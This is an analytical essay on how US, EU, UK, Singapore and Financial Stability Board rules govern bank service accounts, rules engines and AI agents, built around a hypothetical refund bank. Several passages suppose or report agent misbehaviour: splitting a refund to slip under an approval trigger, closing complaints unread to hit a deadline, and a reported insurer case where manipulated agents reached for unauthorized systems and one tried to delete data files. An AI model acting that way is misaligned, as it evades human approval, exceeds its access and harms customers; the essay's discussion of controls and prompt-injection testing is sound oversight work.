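### US guidance on models leaves out all three

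US banks use models to estimate things such as whether a borrower will repay, and supervisors have long advised them on how to test these models. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their main advice, which dated from 2011. The new text, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates.

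A service account doesn't estimate anything, so it isn't a model. The definition also excludes fixed rules if neither their design nor their use is based on such theory. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the refund bank were American, the guidance would cover none of its three systems.

Some rules are harder to classify. A manager who picks a £50 limit because it sounds sensible has used no theory. But a bank might study two years of cash deposits and set an alert at the amount that only 1% exceed. That threshold comes from statistics, so the rule could count as a model even though the engine applies it in the same fixed way as the £50 limit.

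Suppose a bank uses a traditional machine-learning model to score how likely each complaint is to be valid, and staff decide what to do with the score. The guidance covers that model. If the bank replaces it with an agent that reads the complaint and pays the refund, the footnote excludes the agent from the guidance, even though the software now decides more. The agencies still expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for anything the guidance omits, and they did not conclude that agents need less control.

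A bank could still apply much of the guidance to its agent. For the models the guidance covers, the agencies recommend testing before first use, monitoring afterwards and keeping an inventory. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made. At the refund bank, such an expert might ask why the manager judges the agent by the number of cases it closes. The agencies also advise looking for models that share data or assumptions, and the bank could check for this in the two agents that prepare and approve refunds.

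An agent's results are harder to compare with real outcomes. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but no later event shows whether the refund bank's customer deserved her £35, so experienced staff have to judge a sample of cases.

### What US supervisors can enforce

The guidance isn't enforceable, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an "unsafe or unsound" practice, a broad term in US banking law for conduct that puts a bank at abnormal risk. An examiner might use that power against a bank that let an agent post unlimited credits with nobody watching, but the bank and the examiner could disagree about what counts as unsafe or unsound.

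Other US rules are binding and don't depend on whether a system counts as a model. Under federal information security standards, a bank must protect customer information and consider measures such as access controls, dual control and segregation of duties. The OCC relied on these standards in its action against Capital One over the 2019 breach. The standards apply to an agent that reads complaint files just as they applied to Capital One's firewall. Brokers must follow the SEC's market access rule.

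The April guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems, but the law did not change. TD Bank pleaded guilty to crimes, and its monitoring engine's use of fixed rules would not have been a defence.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, says the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request gathers views but creates no duties. One reason to take time is that detailed rules could quickly go out of date. The Asian Banker reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run for hours by themselves, though its chief analytics officer said security concerns still ruled out longer-running ones. In the meantime, a bank may not learn what its supervisor considers unsafe until after a loss.

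### The Financial Stability Board's advice on agents

International guidance deals with agents more directly. The Financial Stability Board described its June 2026 draft as a "menu" of 12 sound practices. Four concern how a firm governs AI as a whole, and the other eight how it selects, tests, supervises and secures each use. Large firms and critical functions need stronger versions than small firms and minor tasks. The Board cannot impose these practices, and following them doesn't excuse a firm from local law.

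The table applies the draft's main advice on agents to the refund bank.

| Advice | What the refund bank could do |
|---|---|
| Give each agent an identifier | Record the agent's own name in the ledger's log, not a shared login |
| Apply least privilege to sub-agents | Stop the sub-agent that summarises letters from posting credits |
| Set out prohibited actions | Block the agent from changing payment details |
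| Limit direct access to payment systems | Keep the ledger's key in a separate checking program |
| Require approval above set values | Send larger credits to a specialist |

The draft also considers an agent that has a minor task but wide access to systems and data, according to FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment*. This case matters because the Board tells firms to match their controls to the importance of each use. The refund program had a minor task, refunding small fees, but its account could at first have paid out £288 billion in a day. The bank should therefore rate an agent by the most it could do with its permissions, as well as by its task.

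The Board published its final report on 15 October. Reuters reported in June that the Board had already asked in its draft for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. In the final version, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval and supervise riskier uses more closely, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The Board told firms it had strengthened this advice because of comments on the draft, growing interest in agents and the distinct risks they pose.

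A risk-based trigger can depend on more than the size of a payment. The refund bank could require approval for a second refund of the same fee, or for a letter that quotes another customer's records. A limit of £500 per payment would catch neither. But the Board leaves the choice of triggers to each firm, so a bank could set a clear trigger of £500 for each credit and still let its agent split a large refund into small ones.

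The Board also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt personnel controls for them. The comparison has some merit, since a bank gives each employee a login and a supervisor, and withdraws access when the employee leaves. It is misleading when a bank relies on an employee's common sense. A new clerk would probably realise that splitting a refund to avoid approval breaks the rule, but an agent may not, and the bank could be running a hundred copies of it. The final text instead says that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, Reuters reports.

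A case study in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) supports the more cautious wording. A large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems they were not authorized to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found this before it could harm a customer, which is a good reason to test an agent with hostile material before giving it real access.

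Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site drawing on an analysis by the law firm Skadden, reports that the final text recommends a unique identifier for every agent, so that a firm can tell agents from human users. It says the text also introduces "least agency", which it describes as close to least privilege. Security specialists often use the term more broadly, to include how much an agent may decide without asking. For example, the refund agent could have very narrow permissions and still decide alone whether a hospital letter is genuine.

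According to Yam News, the final report also names four forms of oversight, including the well-known "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". In the first, a person approves an action before it happens. In the second, a person watches the system and can intervene. The refund bank might use the first for a £400 credit and the second for routine £35 credits. The report also warns that employees who rely too heavily on AI may lose their skills. That would weaken human-in-the-loop oversight, since a specialist who no longer handles complaints may find it harder to spot a bad refund.

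These practices are voluntary, but they could still affect banks. The Financial Stability Board's members include financial authorities from 25 jurisdictions. The law firm Linklaters says in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* that supervisors may use the practices to judge whether a firm is meeting its existing resilience duties. A bank that ignored them might have to explain what it did instead.

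### The EU's binding rules on access and resilience

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding and covers all three kinds of system. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms in the EU. Because DORA covers information and communication technology in general, a firm doesn't have to decide whether a program is a model, a rule or an agent to know that the act applies. The refund bank is British, but any EU subsidiary it had would have to comply.

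Under DORA, firms must limit access to what is needed for approved activities. A more detailed 2024 regulation requires firms to apply least privilege and segregation of duties, identify each person and system that uses their information, and restrict shared accounts as far as possible. Firms must review access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

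The refund bank's original service account would have broken several of these requirements. It could issue unlimited credits, used a shared key and kept permissions it no longer needed. A yearly review could have caught all three problems.

The most useful provisions for a rules engine cover software changes. A firm must record, test, approve and verify each change, and the people who approve it must be independent of those who request it or carry it out. These provisions should also apply when the refund bank adopts a new version of its agent's model, because that is a software change even if the bank has rewritten none of its own code.

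DORA also requires yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions. At least every three years, some large firms must let testers imitate real attackers on live systems. A bank could use these tests to try prompt injection against its agent. A firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of that notice. A bank that can't tell which of its agents made a payment will struggle to meet those deadlines.

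Most banks rent their agent's model from another company, and DORA covers this as well. Contracts must give the firm certain rights to information and audit, and the firm needs a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. EU authorities can also supervise suppliers on which many firms depend. Their first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This supervision may help with a risk the Financial Stability Board raised in its draft. According to The Asian Banker, the Board warned that firms relying on the same few models and suppliers might all react the same way during a downturn.

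DORA is weaker on decisions that an agent makes with authorised access. When the refund agent splits a £90 refund in two, nobody has gained unauthorised access, no system has failed and no software has changed. The firm still has a general duty to manage technology risk, but DORA doesn't specifically require it to add up an agent's payments. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap for refunds, because the high-risk uses it lists in finance are judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance.

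### Britain relies on existing rules about outcomes

Britain's FCA has long said that it will not write rules specifically for AI, so a British bank has to work out how general rules apply to its agent. The FCA's complaints rules require a firm to investigate each complaint competently, diligently and impartially, and usually to send a final response within eight weeks. If the refund agent closed every case unread to meet its Friday deadline, the bank would breach the requirement to investigate, even if it lost no money. The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, also requires the bank to act to deliver good outcomes for its retail customers.

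These rules cover harm that the exposure bound leaves out. They also apply when a rules engine or a clerk refuses valid complaints. Their weakness is that a bank may discover a breach only when customers complain about how it handled their complaints.

Individuals can be liable too. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager of a bank is responsible for a defined part of the business and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using agents that the business and its senior managers still hold these obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). At the refund bank, the senior manager for complaints would want evidence of reasonable steps, such as test results, the agent's limits and a record of what happened when reviewers found mistakes.

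On 19 October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which uses examples of good and poor practice to advise firms on how to apply its rules. The guidance concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises clients to compare each of their AI uses with the examples.

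The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed a month later and covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to moving money, arranging loans or making investments at speed. Some of these products may need FCA authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they change. For example, a budgeting agent that only shows a customer her spending might not need authorisation until an update lets it choose her investments.

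This advice builds on the Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026 to study AI in retail finance. The review made seven recommendations, and the FCA plans to reconsider which activities need authorisation. The FCA will leave the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The law firm Freshfields (2026) says the review shifts the focus from checking a system at deployment towards monitoring it as it runs, because AI models can change often, depend on other companies' data and produce plausible but wrong answers. The review also calls for clear permissions, auditable records and reliable ways to escalate problems.

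British supervisors take a broader view of fixed rules than the US agencies do. In its 2023 statement on model risk, the PRA asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts to complex rules that materially affect business decisions, even if those rules don't count as models. A monitoring engine with hundreds of scenarios, like TD Bank's, would be a good candidate, but the £50 refund rule is too simple.

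### Singapore combines binding notices with guidelines

Singapore has a few narrow binding rules and a larger body of advice. Under notices from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, a bank must secure every administrative account, report a serious technology incident within an hour of discovering it, and limit each critical system's unplanned downtime to four hours a year. The rule on administrative accounts may not cover the refund bank's service account, because that account has full power over customers' balances but not over the ledger software.

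The MAS's broader 2021 guidelines on technology risk call for least privilege, segregation of duties and "never alone", the principle that no one can perform a sensitive function alone. The text concerns staff, but the refund bank could apply it to programs, so that no single account or agent can both approve and post a large credit. Guidelines don't bind a bank as a notice does, but the MAS considers compliance with them when it assesses the bank's risk.

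In November 2025 the MAS proposed separate guidelines for all financial firms on their use of AI, including agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The refund agent would rate low on impact because each refund is small, but high on reliance because the bank leaves the decision to it. In January 2026 Singapore's technology agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary framework on agents for every industry. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment and to define the points at which a person must approve its actions.

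### Should the guidance be firmer?

Large banks broadly supported the Financial Stability Board's draft. JPMorgan Chase told the Board that its practices for agents were largely consistent with the draft. The practices it listed include tracing what each agent does, giving it an identity and least-privilege access, setting escalation points for riskier actions, assigning a responsible person, and using circuit breakers, which stop a process automatically when something goes wrong. JPMorgan's response describes the controls the bank intends to have but gives no measure of how often they work.

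The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, asked the Board to keep the text based on principles and neutral between technologies. It did not want the practices or case studies to become prescriptive. For example, the draft describes a firm that keeps its agents away from financial accounts and customers. If supervisors treated that example as a rule, no bank could use an agent to pay refunds, even within tight limits.

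Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the committee that received the GFMA's letter. In July, she argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). A bank would then not have to write a long risk assessment for an agent that books meeting rooms. This approach works only if someone checks that the use is low-risk, because an agent with a harmless task can still have dangerous permissions.

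Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asked the Board to make at least one test compulsory, for unacceptable bias in AI that affects consumers. It based its argument on examinations of US credit-card and car lenders, in which supervisors found that AI scores produced unequal results and that the lenders had no systems to detect them. The refund agent could have the same fault if it accepted fluent writers' accounts more often than other customers'. The bank's losses would give it no reason to look for this fault, but it could do so by giving the agent pairs of complaints with the same facts, one well written and one clumsy, and comparing its decisions.

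An individual respondent, Stephen T, wanted firms to test whether they can shut an agent down and withdraw the credentials of its sub-agents. He also warned that criminals could use agents to pass stolen money through many accounts in seconds. Each bank might see only a few ordinary payments and miss a pattern that would be obvious to someone who could see all of them. A bank cannot fix that by improving its own controls, so the case for regulators to act is stronger here than for most risks inside a single firm.

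In Britain, some of the pressure for firmer action came from Parliament. The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the positions of the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury on AI were exposing the public to "potentially serious harm", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. The committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026, and the October examples met that deadline. The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), had also asked for clarity, telling regulators that it was unclear how existing principles applied to agents, particularly on liability.

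Binding rules don't guarantee good controls: Knight Capital's router failed while the market access rule was in force. But the rule gave the SEC a clear basis for a fine and gave other brokers a reason to check their own limits. Voluntary guidance gives a supervisor less basis for action when a bank has chosen weak triggers.

Regulators could sensibly make a few basic duties binding and leave numerical limits to each bank. They could require every bank to give each agent an identity, enforce its limits outside the model, and prove that the bank can stop the agent and its sub-agents. These duties don't depend on which model the bank uses, so they should stay useful longer than a fixed payment threshold. The bank would still have to decide whether its agent may refund £50 or £500, and justify that choice to its supervisor.

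The table sets out where the main rules stand for each kind of system.

| System | Binding rules | Guidance | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | DORA's access limits and regular reviews; US information security standards; Singapore's notice on administrative accounts | The MAS's technology risk guidelines | Outside the EU, few binding rules say how often to review what a program's account can do |
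| Rules engine | DORA's rules on software changes; trading controls in the US and EU; anti-money-laundering law; British complaints rules | The PRA's advice on complex rules; US model guidance only if statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind the rules | Little says how often a bank must check that an old rule still suits its customers |
| AI agent | The same access, security and consumer rules; the Senior Managers Regime in Britain | The Financial Stability Board's final report; the FCA's 2026 guidance; Singapore's framework for agents | US model guidance excludes agents; no specific rule says when a refund agent must ask a person or requires a bank to add up its actions |
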